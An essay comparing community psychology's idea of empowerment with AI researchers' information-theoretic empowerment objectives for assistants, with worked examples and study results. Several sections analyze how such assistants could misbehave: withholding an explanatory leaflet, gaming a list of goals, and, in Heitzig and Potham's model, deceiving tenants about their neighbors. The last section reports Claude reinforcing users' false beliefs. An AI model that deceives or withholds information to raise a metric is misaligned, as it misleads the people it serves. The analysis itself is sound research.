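Community psychologists are still trying to tie psychological empowerment more closely to power. Ellison and Langhout (2025), in *Critical realism methodology as a guiding framework for interdisciplinary theory enrichment*, start from critical realism, a philosophy of science on which social structures are real and have effects whether or not anyone notices them. If that is right, a person's sense of control is evidence, sometimes poor, about the structures around her. They combine empowerment theory with feminist work by Black and Indigenous women and other women of color, and Social Reproduction Theory, which studies how the work of feeding, raising and caring for people keeps an economy going. They want an anticapitalist and feminist account that helps people act against unjust arrangements.

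Ellison's dissertation, *Collaborative Competence as Relational Praxis Among Community Organizers*, suggests one way to study this. She mapped the relationships among 29 organizers of an academic workers' union, interviewed 12 of them, and examined how the organizers dealt with systems of oppression that they were reproducing. A union can win a contract while a few members do most of the tiring work of holding the group together, and a questionnaire about confidence would be unlikely to detect that.

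*Reconceptualizando el empoderamiento en clave del derecho a la autodeterminación* (Bustamante-Rivera, Zambrano-Constanzo and Campos-Melo, 2025), a proposal from Chile, rethinks empowerment in terms of the right to self-determination. It draws on a review of the literature on empowerment and Indigenous rights, and on the authors' own work with Indigenous communities in Latin America and Canada. The paper notes that some states tried to replace "self-determination" with "empowerment" in international negotiations, and that Indigenous peoples rejected the change because it fell short of what they wanted. Self-determination is a right of peoples to decide their political status and run their own affairs. A state could respect a person's sense of control and still license a mine on her people's land.

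Bustamante-Rivera and colleagues therefore reinterpret several elements of the theory for work with Indigenous peoples:

| Element | Their reinterpretation |
|---|---|
| Sense of control | Control by communities and peoples over their own lives, and over interference by states, companies and NGOs |
| Leadership | Recognition of each people's own system of authority, which may be hereditary or rest on the knowledge of elders |
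| Participation | Each people's own ways of taking part, including ceremony |
| Critical awareness | Freeing people's thinking from colonial and patriarchal assumptions |

They also question the theory's distinction between organizations, communities and the wider society, which doesn't fit peoples such as the Huron-Wendat in Canada, who are a single community. They want outsiders to obtain free, prior and informed consent, the standard in the 2007 United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights. This makes control something one can check, by finding out whether a company got the community's consent before it started digging.

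But if control moves from persons to peoples, a people may govern itself while some of its members still have no say, and hereditary authority makes this more likely. Bustamante-Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that patriarchal relations can exist within an Indigenous people as well as between it and the colonizing society, but recognizing a people's existing authorities may strengthen the patriarchal relations within it. Their proposal works better alongside a theory of individual empowerment than as a replacement for it, and they don't claim that it replaces Indigenous peoples' own concepts either.

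### How much room the theory leaves

Zimmerman could say that his theory is stricter than its critics suggest. Someone who understands a setting well will usually know if she has no influence there, and will find it hard to believe otherwise. So accurate understanding and a strong sense of control should occur together mainly in people who have some control.

This narrows the gap between psychological empowerment and actual power but doesn't close it. The intrapersonal component includes confidence in one's own abilities, which can last through many defeats, and people can reasonably expect to win later. Questionnaires don't check whether respondents' beliefs are true, and a total score can hide a poor understanding of how likely they are to succeed.

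A mother on the New Haven council could come to every meeting, speak well, know exactly why the teachers got their way, and be sure that she could change the school if she kept at it, yet lose every vote for three years. Under Zimmerman's theory, she could still rank near the top in psychological empowerment, even though she would rank near the bottom on a measure that counted only her control over the school's decisions.

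## Empowerment in AI research as control over future states

AI researchers measure what they call "empowerment" in bits. Their measure resembles the one that would rank the New Haven mother near the bottom, because it leaves out whether a person feels capable. The term "formal empowerment" distinguishes it from the community psychologists' concept.

### Bits and channels

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a friend hides in one of four rooms at random, two such questions are enough to find her, so learning where she is gives you 2 bits. With N equally likely possibilities, the figure is log2 N. When some possibilities are likelier than others, there is less to learn. The general formula, called entropy, is:

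- H = the sum, over all possibilities, of *p* × log2(1/*p*)

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. For an action and its outcome:

- I(action; outcome) = H(action) − H(action, once the outcome is known)

Suppose a woman stands in a hall with four doors to four different rooms and walks through one at random. A man who didn't see her choose has 2 bits of uncertainty about which door she took. If he then finds her in one of the rooms, he knows the door, so the mutual information between door and room is 2 bits. If all four doors opened on the same room, he would learn nothing about her choice by finding her there, and the mutual information would be 0.

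The mutual information would also be 0 if she always took the left-hand door, because he would know her choice in advance, even though she could still go to any of the four rooms. To measure what she can do, one finds the way of choosing that makes the mutual information as large as possible. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, called this maximum the capacity of a channel, such as a telephone line. Here the channel runs from her actions to the later state of the world.

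Suppose two of the four doors open on the same room. If she picks all four equally often, she ends up in that room half the time, and the mutual information is 1.5 bits. If she picks each of those two doors one time in six and each of the others one time in three, all three rooms are equally likely, and the mutual information rises to log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. This is the maximum, so it is the capacity, and the fourth door adds nothing to it. *Efficient Empowerment*, a 2015 paper on faster ways to compute empowerment, describes capacity as essentially a count of the different next states that the actions can lead to.

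Unreliable actions lower empowerment. If an elevator has two buttons for two floors and always works, the channel capacity from button to floor is 1 bit. If it goes to the wrong floor one time in ten, the capacity falls to about 0.53 bits, although the passenger still gets where she wants 90 percent of the time.

### The definition of 2005

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced the measure in *Empowerment*. They wanted a general way to tell which situations are good for an animal or a robot, so that engineers wouldn't have to design a new goal for every task. Sugar is good for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and they thought that all three give their owners more options.

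A count of available actions won't do as a measure of options, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results. Channel capacity deals with both problems. Their definition, in words, is:

- formal empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing *n* actions in a row, of I(the *n* actions; what the agent senses *n* steps later)

"Agent" here means anything that acts, including a person. If an agent on a large grid can stay put or move to one of the four neighboring squares at each step, it has 125 possible sequences of three actions, but these lead to only 25 different squares. When the agent can sense its position, its three-step formal empowerment is therefore log2 25, or about 4.64 bits. Near a wall, it can reach fewer squares, so its empowerment is lower.

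Empowerment depends on the number of steps considered. At one step, the woman in the hall has 2 bits whether the four rooms are dead ends or lead out into a city. Over more steps, she has more if the rooms lead into the city.

Empowerment also depends on what counts as a different result. Klyubin and colleagues considered only effects that the agent can sense. A neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a neuron fire, but if you never perceive the result, it isn't part of your empowerment. Turning a page with the left hand or the right gives the same result if only the visible page counts, and two results if the feeling in the hands counts too. Later researchers often use the state of the surroundings instead of the agent's senses. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit, with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future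 state the agent seeks to control.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, use a corkscrew to explain the appeal of empowerment. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have never worked out how it would affect their lives. They like to be prepared, and formal empowerment attempts to measure preparedness. It covers only the potential to change things, so a person's empowerment doesn't fall if they never use the corkscrew. An agent that can't affect anything it perceives has an empowerment of 0, which Salge and colleagues regard as equivalent to death.

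Some experiments suggest that having more options is a good stand-in for success at ordinary tasks. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) mentions a system that learned to balance a pole with no reward except its own empowerment, presumably because a pole that has fallen over leaves little to control. The paper also reports that simulated robots trained with empowerment added to the usual reward did better early in training than those trained with other leading methods, and about as well by the end.

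But formal empowerment doesn't measure usefulness, as Klyubin and colleagues pointed out in 2005. If a creature living in total darkness could produce a flash that its eyes could see, evolution guided by empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash had no use.

### Raising someone else's empowerment

An assistant usually has to know what a person wants before it can help. Engineers can program the goal, or the assistant can infer it from what the person does, but this is difficult when there are many possible goals or nobody can list them. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed training the assistant to increase the person's ability to control her surroundings instead. If the woman in the hall finds all the doors locked, the assistant can unlock them without guessing where she wants to go.

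Computing channel capacity exactly takes too long for an assistant that has to react in real time, so Du and colleagues used a faster substitute. The assistant simulates the person making random moves and measures how widely the end points vary. If blocks hem the person in, the simulated moves end close together, and the assistant gets a higher score for moving a block away. This score is added to its ordinary reward. They tested the method in a simple grid world and in a lunar lander game, where people steered with the assistant's help, and reported better results than methods that guess the person's goal. NeurIPS accepted the paper, with a criticism in the summary review that the test environments were simplistic.

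Someone's end points can vary more when she has fewer options. If random moves leave her at either end of a corridor of eleven squares with equal probability, her position has a variance of 25, but she can reach only two squares, which is 1 bit. If they leave her on any of the eleven squares with equal probability, the variance is only 10, but she can reach all eleven, which is 3.46 bits.

### Effective empowerment

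Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, changed what the assistant tries to increase. Formal empowerment depends on the best possible mix of actions, which may be a mix that nobody would choose. They used the mutual information between the actions a person actually tends to take and the states that follow, and called it effective empowerment:

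- effective empowerment = the expected sum, over all times *t*, of γ^*t* × I(the person's action at *t*; a later state)

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and values closer to 1 give the distant future more weight. Because the sum covers the future, an assistant can increase the sum by helping someone reach a state where her choices will matter more.

The method estimates this quantity with neural networks that learn to tell states that followed a given moment from states taken from elsewhere in the recorded play. One estimate uses the person's latest action and another leaves it out. The assistant gets a reward if knowing the action makes the later state much easier to predict, because that means the action mattered. In the hall with four doors, a woman who picks at random has a 1/4 probability of being in any given room. Once we know which door she picked, the probability that she is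 in the room behind it is 1. The ratio is 4, and log2 4 is 2 bits.

Under this definition, someone who always goes through the same door because it leads to her desk has an effective empowerment of 0 in the hall. Purposeful behavior is often predictable, so an assistant could score better with a person who changes her mind.

Myers and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the measure to what people want:

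- √(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/*e*) × the person's average reward

Here *e* is about 2.718, and β measures how consistently the person chooses actions that serve her. The theorem holds when γ is close enough to 1. An assistant that achieves high effective empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward, although a person could also do well while the measure is low.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first, which Myers and colleagues call ergodicity, is that some way of acting gives every state of the world a chance of occurring. This seems fairly harmless. The second, skill coverage, is that the rewards people might care about are spread evenly over all states. This is much harder to believe, because it makes a particular arrangement of dust on the floor as likely to matter to someone as being at home. The theorem also averages over all these possible rewards, so it guarantees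 nothing for a person with particular wishes.

The team's main experiments used Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two cooks prepare dishes in an awkward kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players took the part of the human. The scores are rewards in the game, on three kitchen layouts:

| Layout | Effective empowerment | Inferring the human's reward | Variance of end points | Random assistant |
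|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

Effective empowerment performed best on every layout. Neither of the other trained assistants clearly beat the random assistant on any layout, so the random assistant is the fairest comparison, and effective empowerment outperformed it by 21 to 40 percent. In the grid world, Du and colleagues' method learned faster on the easiest version, which had two blocks, but did worse than a random assistant when there were more blocks.

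In one game, the assistant waited until the human put an onion in an empty pot and then added another there, although a second pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues present this as following the human's lead. A hungry customer might have preferred that the assistant finish filling the second pot.

No real people took part, and the assistant has to be able to see what the human does. Myers and colleagues also assume a single human, so the measure leaves out effects on anyone else.

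### A code assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the same idea to programming assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often start well and then go on to write a function the programmer didn't want. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and then stops. Their training method has four steps:

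1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate how probable the text after the cut is, one piece at a time.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write exactly that continuation and then stop.

The threshold is 2^−η, where η is a number the researchers choose. With η = 0.32, the value in their simulations, the continuation ends before its total probability drops below about 80 percent. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5, the assistant learns to write the first three. The fourth is uncertain, so the programmer should decide it.

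Typing predictable text gives the programmer little effective empowerment because such text carries little information about the future. The mutual information between the next piece of text and the rest of the program can't exceed the entropy of that piece, which is low when a model can easily predict it. The assistant therefore types such text for the programmer.

The inequality works in only one direction, so text that is hard to predict, such as a choice between two equally good variable names, may still have little effect. An assistant trained this way will sometimes stop for decisions that don't matter, but this seems better than making an important decision for someone.

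In the simulations, a language model acted as the programmer on 554 competition problems. The assistant could suggest text, which the simulated programmer accepted or rejected before writing a little more. For at least one of the models tested, an assistant trained with the method led to more than twice the share of problems solved with the strongest alternative. Language models wrote the programs in both the training data and this test, though people wrote the problems.

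In the 18-person study, human programmers each worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. The comparison assistant was an untrained version of the same model, with suggestions limited to 20 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models work with. In this study η was 4, which lets a continuation run until its total probability falls to about 6 percent.

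| | Trained to empower | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the 18 participants, 14 (78 percent) said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. If people had no real preference, at least 14 would choose it by chance only 1.5 percent of the time (a one-sided test), and a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 3 percent of the time (a two-sided test). Participants split 11 to 7 on which assistant made more relevant suggestions, which could easily be chance.

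The figures also imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions each from the trained assistant and about 21 from the other, so its appeal came more from interrupting less than from writing more of their code. Another way of keeping suggestions short might have pleased them too. The study measured what people preferred, accepted and deleted, but not whether they solved the problem sooner. Its evidence for the method is encouraging, but it comes from competition problems and a small model.

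### The case for these objectives

The main argument for training an assistant to increase someone's control is that a wrong guess about their goal can be worse than no guess. Suppose an assistant is 70 percent sure that a woman in a hall with four doors wants to go to the kitchen. Opening the kitchen door and shutting the others to save heat would fail her three times in ten, while opening all four would never fail her. Myers and colleagues add that people often don't act in line with their goals, don't know what they are, or change them. An assistant that infers a slightly wrong goal and pursues it hard can do serious harm.

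The other argument is that this approach respects people's choices. An assistant with a fixed idea of the good life would push everyone toward it, whereas one that increases people's control leaves them to decide how to use it. Myers and colleagues compare such an assistant to a good parent who helps a child make her own choices without prescribing the best outcome. Rappaport would have had some sympathy with this, since he objected to experts who decide what other people need. Measuring control in bits also avoids most of the psychologists' difficulties with questionnaires, because the measure doesn't depend on whether people agree with statements about how public officials behave, and a bit means the same in a grid world as in a kitchen.

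The method Ellis and colleagues used also has a practical advantage, because it needs only existing programs and no human ratings. Many companies train assistants on people's ratings of their answers, but ratings are expensive, and training on them can teach an assistant to flatter or manipulate. Ellis and colleagues also cite Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, who found that language model agents with higher effective empowerment tend to do better at their tasks. This suggests that effective empowerment measures something useful outside small grid worlds.

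The claims of neutrality need some qualification. Someone has to choose how far ahead to look and which differences between states count. If a designer leaves wall color out of the description of a house, the assistant will give no weight to a person's wish to paint the walls. Valuing options is also a view of what is good for people. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have fewer choices of vacation for years, so an assistant that counted only options might try to dissuade them. The code assistant also guesses what a person wants, though cautiously, when it predicts what she will type next.

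Still, choosing which parts of the world to describe is much less intrusive than choosing a person's goals. In many everyday cases, such as a locked door or a broken elevator, more control would help a person reach almost any goal.

### Counting goals instead of states

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed a different measure in August 2026. It starts from a list of goals that a person might have and asks, for each of them, how likely she would be to reach it if she tried. This is her capability for that goal, and it can include a discount for goals that take longer. Capability-based power adds the capabilities up:

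- capability-based power = log2 of the sum, over all goals, of capability^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so the measure favors reliability. Suppose the list consists of four rooms the woman might want to reach. If she can reach all four for certain, her power is log2 4, or 2. With ζ = 2, her power is 1 if she can reach two rooms for certain and the other two not at all, and 0 if she can reach each of the four half the time. An assistant that maximized this measure would therefore choose two rooms she can always reach over four she can each reach half the time.

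The measure is close to Pratto's definition of empowerment as the ability to achieve one's goals. Neither requires knowing which goal the person has.

In a preprint dated November 2026, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, relate this to formal empowerment through a quantity between the two, which they call goal revelation. It is the mutual information between a person's goal and everything that then happens:

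- goal revelation = H(goal) − H(goal, once one has watched what happened)

If the woman wants one of four rooms, and an observer who initially thinks each room equally likely can tell from what happens next which one she wants, goal revelation is 2 bits. This is the maximum, because the observer had only 2 bits to learn.

The main theorem puts the quantities in order:

- a floor set by capability-based power ≤ goal revelation ≤ the information that the person's actual actions carry into events ≤ formal empowerment

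Reading from the right, the actions a person takes can't carry more information than the best possible mix of actions, which is how formal empowerment is defined. Her goal can affect the world only through her actions, so watching events can't reveal more about the goal than the actions carried. Finally, if people usually reach the goals they pursue, an observer can guess the goal by seeing which one they reached. The better their chances, the less often he is wrong, and a standard result called Fano's inequality turns his error rate into bits:

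- floor = log2 N − h(*q*) − *q* × log2(N − 1), with *q* = 1 − 2^power / N

N is the number of goals, *q* is the observer's maximum error rate, and h(*q*) is the entropy of an event with probability *q*. When *q* is no better than the error rate of blind guessing, the floor is 0. With two goals, each reached 90 percent of the time, and ζ set to 1, *q* is 0.1 and the floor is 0.53 bits, the same as the capacity of the faulty elevator.

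A person with high capability-based power therefore has at least some formal empowerment. But a person with formal empowerment doesn't necessarily have high capability-based power, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct examples to show how badly that inference can fail.

### The toggle board

In one example, a person stands in a hub from which she might want to enter any of four rooms. There is also a board with seven switches that flip back and forth but do nothing else. The assistant can either make the doors work and freeze the switches, or make the switches work and block the doors. The person has three moves.

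If the switches work, she can flip one of seven switches or wait at each move. Over three moves, that gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or log2 512 = 9 bits. If the doors work, she can enter one of four rooms on her first, second or third move, or never enter one. That gives 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits.

| The assistant makes these work | Formal empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching the room she wants |
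|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

An assistant that maximized formal empowerment would trap her in the hub with a board of useless switches. The gap grows without limit as the number of switches or moves increases.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count the whole history, while the 2005 definition counts only the end state. The 2005 definition still gives the board a higher value than the doors, because three moves on the board can leave it in 64 different patterns (6 bits), while the doors allow only five end points, the four rooms and the hub (2.32 bits).

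Effective empowerment gives a better result in this example. The person wants to enter a room, so she tries the doors. If they don't open, her actions have no effect and carry 0 bits of information. If they do open, her actions carry 2 bits, provided she is equally likely to want any of the rooms. An assistant that maximized effective empowerment would therefore open the doors. The result could change if she gave up on the doors and started flipping the switches out of boredom, because every flip would then count as influence.

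The board also illustrates the skill coverage assumption in Myers and colleagues' theorem. With five places to be and 128 patterns of switches, the world has 640 states. The theorem assumes that people's rewards are spread evenly over all of them, as if someone were as likely to want a particular pattern of switches as to want to be in a particular room.

Real assistants seldom face a choice between doors and useless switches, but the example is relevant to them because most environments contain many more details that a person could change than details she cares about. A phone with a hundred wallpaper settings would score very high on formal empowerment even if it couldn't make calls.

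### The scrambled interface

Goal revelation fails in a different way. Suppose a device has two buttons for two goals, and each button works 90 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing. An observer can nearly always tell the person's goal from the result, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the wires were swapped so that each button brought about the other goal, goal revelation would still be 0.9 bits. The observer could work out what she wanted by reversing the results, even though she would never get it.

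Channel capacity has the same limitation, because it doesn't change when someone relabels the outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite work by Siddharth Reddy and others, who noticed that shuffling the keys of an assistive interface doesn't change how much information key presses carry about the results. Capability-based power does reflect the swap, because each capability drops from 90 percent to 0. This assumes that the person keeps pressing the same buttons, but someone who understood the swap could press the other one.

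### Agreement in ordinary cases

Because constructed examples can't show how often things go wrong, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments. Each had 50 situations, and the person in it had eight actions and wanted one of five outcomes. Formal empowerment averaged 0.585 bits and goal revelation 0.497 bits, so about 85 percent of the person's potential influence was the kind that reveals what she wants.

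Ruiz-Serra and colleagues checked which situation scored highest on each measure in each environment. The same situation scored highest on formal empowerment and goal revelation 57.8 percent of the time, and on goal revelation and the lower bound from capability-based power 41.8 percent of the time. They compare this to a coin flip, but that understates the agreement, because with 50 situations, two unrelated measures would agree about 2 percent of the time. On average, the situation with the highest goal revelation also had higher formal empowerment than 98 percent of the others.

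The preprint acknowledges that these environments favored agreement because every outcome was something the person might want and no wires were crossed. The results suggest that a control objective works well when designers have already left out useless details but can fail badly when they haven't.

The preprint is new, and other researchers have had little time to examine it. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did the derivations and drafted the text under the direction of one of the three researchers. The toggle board is simple enough to check by hand, and the proofs rest on standard results. Heitzig is also one of the two people who proposed capability-based power, but the preprint doesn't claim that any of the measures would be safe for an AI system to maximize.

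A weakness of capability-based power is that whoever writes its list of goals decides what counts, which brings back some of the paternalism that control objectives were supposed to avoid. If the list leaves out painting the walls, a person's measured power won't change when she loses the ability to paint them. An assistant needs a model of how the person would pursue each goal, including goals she has never had, and errors in that model make the measure of power less accurate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that an assistant that maximizes capability-based power can game the choice of list. One way would presumably be to favor goals that are easy to reach.

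## What the control measure leaves out about a person's understanding

Capability-based power depends on how a person would pursue each goal, so it can fall if she doesn't know how to reach them. Formal empowerment can't fall for this reason, because it depends only on what her actions could do. Zimmerman counted understanding a setting as one of the three components of psychological empowerment, which suggests an objection to assistants that maximize control:

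1. Formal empowerment measures how much a person's actions could affect later states if she chose the best possible mix of actions.
2. To get what she wants, she has to know what her actions do.
3. The AI researchers' models assume that she sees the whole state of the world, and don't record separately what she knows about how it works.
4. Therefore, her score can stay high even if she is lost.

The first premise is the definition. The second comes from Zimmerman and is only a tendency, since people also succeed through luck or good advice. The third describes the researchers' models. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the person and the assistant share one state and have no separate observations, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also assume that everything is visible.

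The conclusion comes from combining the psychologists' theory with the AI researchers' definitions, so it should not be attributed to either group. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare formal measures with each other. Ellis and colleagues mention in passing that psychologists use similar objectives to explain parts of human learning.

A person can also see everything without knowing how it works, as when a tenant sees every form on the counter of a housing office but doesn't know what any of them does. Channel capacity is the most a telephone line can carry if the people at both ends have agreed on a code that suits the line, and the tenant is like a caller who never got the code. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues are clear about this limit, describing the best possible mix of actions as a way to score a situation, not a prediction of what the person will do.

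### Eight forms

Suppose a housing office has eight forms, numbered 1 to 8, with no explanation of what they do. One brings an inspector, another opens a case for lower rent, a third puts the tenant on the list for a different apartment, and so on. The effect of each form never changes, and no two forms have the same effect. A tenant who can file one form therefore has a formal empowerment of log2 8, or 3 bits, whether or not she knows which form is which.

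| Tenant | Formal empowerment | Effective empowerment | Gets the outcome she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a form at random | 3 bits | 3 bits | 1 time in 8 |
| Knows the forms, always wants an inspector | 3 bits | 0 bits | Always |
| Knows the forms, equally likely to want any outcome | 3 bits | 3 bits | Always |
| Has all the forms mixed up, equally likely to want any outcome | 3 bits | 3 bits | Never |

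The second tenant has an effective empowerment of 0, like the woman who always takes the door to her desk. The first tenant's choice carries 3 bits because neither she nor anyone else can predict it.

Suppose an assistant could give the first tenant a leaflet that explains the forms. Her formal empowerment would stay at 3 bits, so an assistant that maximized it would have no reason to give her the leaflet. If all she ever wants is an inspector, the leaflet would lower her effective empowerment from 3 bits to 0, so an assistant that maximized that instead would have a reason to withhold the leaflet. Adding a ninth form with a new effect would raise her formal empowerment to 3.17 bits and cut her chance of picking the right form to 1 in 9.

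These figures are for a single filing. Over a longer period, an inspector's visit might lead to situations where her choices matter more. But that would depend on how this particular office happens to work, and in another office the leaflet might never have that effect.

### Counting what people really do

The best defense of effective empowerment is that its score reflects ignorance through behavior, since someone who has never heard of an option won't choose it, and the option then adds nothing to her score. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents this dependence on behavior as an advantage over formal empowerment, because the assistant then helps people reach the states they want instead of every possible state.

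This is right about options people don't know exist. If the tenant has heard only of forms 1 and 2 and picks between them at random, her effective empowerment is 1 bit. Telling her about the other six would raise it, provided she started using them. An assistant with this objective therefore has some reason to tell people what they could do, but no reason to explain which option would serve them.

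The theorem that connects effective empowerment to people's rewards guarantees nothing for the tenant who picks actions at random. Her β, which measures how consistently she chooses actions that serve her, is 0. It would be above 0 only if she could tell to some extent which actions those are, so the theorem assumes some of the understanding that is missing according to the objection.

### Modeling a confused person

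Capability-based power does much better with the eight forms. In an earlier version of the measure, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, wanted to count the goals a person can reach given her information and her cognitive limits. They suggest setting the exponent ζ to 2. If a tenant has the same chance of success whichever of the eight outcomes she wants, this gives:

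- capability-based power = log2(8 × chance²) = 3 + 2 × log2(chance)

The tenant who knows the forms scores 3, and the tenant who guesses scores −3, so the leaflet can raise the score by 6 without adding any forms. A tenant who can rule out four forms for any outcome she wants scores −1. Someone who can't influence an outcome that is certain anyway scores 0. The guessing tenant scores lower because the measure also penalizes uncertainty.

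To compute the score, the assistant needs a model of the person. In Heitzig and Potham's model, she acts partly from habit and partly by choosing, with some errors, what seems best for her goal. This gives the assistant a reason to limit how many options it offers, if it controls the menu:

- best number of options ≈ (*e*^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2 and β = 2, power is highest with about 6 options. By this model, a tenant would pick the right form 51 percent of the time from eight forms and 60 percent of the time from six. Dropping two forms raises her power only from 1.08 to 1.09, because she can no longer get two of the outcomes at all. If the assistant explained the forms instead, and this raised her β to 4, she would pick the right one of eight 89 percent of the time, and her power would be 2.65. So explaining can score higher than simplifying on this measure, as long as the assistant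 is able to explain.

Heitzig and Potham's assistant would also sometimes ask people to confirm a command. In a simple case where a person errs 10 percent of the time, it would ask twice before obeying. Asking again helps someone who pressed the wrong button by accident, but it does little for a tenant who is guessing, because she knows no more the second time.

In their main equations, a person can be wrong about what other people will do, but her other errors come from habit or chance. A tenant might firmly believe that form 3 brings the inspector, when form 5 does. The equations can represent her mistake only if a designer writes it in as a habit.

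If the assistant wrongly assumes that the guessing tenant knows the forms, it will measure her control as 3 instead of −3 and conclude that she doesn't need the leaflet. Likewise, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' results apply to a real person only to the extent that the model of that person is accurate. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, including models of how people behave, and compare this to wishful thinking.

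Heitzig and Potham's assistant would sometimes have a reason to mislead people. Suppose a landlord repairs the heating only if most tenants complain, and each tenant would stay quiet if she knew how unreliable her neighbors are. The assistant could raise everybody's power by telling each tenant that the others have already complained. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this incentive and suggest a penalty for gaps between what people expect each other to do and what they actually do. They also say it isn't clear that the behavior is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases people's power overall. By Zimmerman's theory, the tenants would have their heating back but understand less about who or what causes outcomes in their building.

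### When an assistant has a reason to teach

A tenant may deal with the housing office for 20 years. An assistant designed to increase her control over that whole period might spend an hour explaining the forms, because she would benefit every time she filed one. Similarly, Heitzig and Potham say their "intuition" is that an assistant with their objective would teach people useful skills and give them information.

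They haven't tested this. In their experiment, a simulated robot shared a small grid with a simulated person, and a locked door blocked the person's path. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. That is a good way to deal with a locked door, but the person didn't need to learn anything.

An assistant has a reason to teach a person only if the state includes what she knows and the model allows her to learn. Otherwise an explanation changes nothing that the assistant keeps track of, and the time spent on it looks wasted. Heitzig and Potham let β vary between states, which would be one way to include learning. The state of a cooking game, by contrast, mainly records the cooks, the pots and the ingredients. A researcher could add what a cook has learned, but would then have to estimate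 it for real people, whose knowledge can't be observed directly.

Even then, an assistant that is always available can raise someone's power without teaching her anything. If the tenant only has to say "I want an inspector" and the assistant picks the form, she gets every outcome she wants, and her capability-based power is 3. If the assistant is available 95 percent of the time and she guesses when it isn't, her chance of success is about 96 percent and her power is 2.87, so teaching could add at most 0.13. If the assistant were available only half the time, teaching could add up to 1.66.

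The assistant's reason to teach people therefore depends mainly on how likely it thinks it is to be absent. Heitzig and Potham propose making it assume a small probability of breaking down, or even of turning against people, which would give it a reason to reduce their dependence on it. How much it taught would then depend on the probability the designers chose.

A tenant who relies on an assistant instead of studying the forms can't easily tell when it is wrong, just as she can't with an organizer's or a lawyer's advice. Relying on it may still be reasonable if the assistant is reliable. Few people regret not knowing how to repair their phones, and she may have better uses for her time.

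### False beliefs in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies how talking to an AI assistant affects people's understanding. It calls someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest, and an assistant leads her to believe that the area is degraded scrubland. She can still support or oppose the project as before, so a measure of control wouldn't change, but she may now support a project she would hate if she knew the truth.

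This comes closer to Zimmerman's idea of understanding than any of the formal measures, but it concerns outcomes rather than abilities. Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering, as with someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. By their definition, the tenant who lets an assistant choose her forms isn't disempowered, as long as her beliefs are accurate and the forms serve her values. In Zimmerman's theory, she would still lack some understanding.

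They analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. A small version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger version rated the rest. More than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Because the researchers usually couldn't see what a person believed or valued, they mostly rated the *potential* for harm:

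- **Distorted beliefs.** The potential was severe in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048 percent of all conversations, there were signs that someone had actually come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory.
- **Distorted value judgments.** Severe potential was rarer, but still occurred in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. The researchers found no signs that it had led to harm.
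- **Distorted actions.** Severe potential was again between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. In 0.018 percent of conversations, there were signs of harm, as when people regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them.

In the cases of distorted beliefs, Claude rarely made things up and more often agreed with what people already suspected. These beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, which Zimmerman would count as part of understanding a setting. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent, and was below 1 percent in software development.

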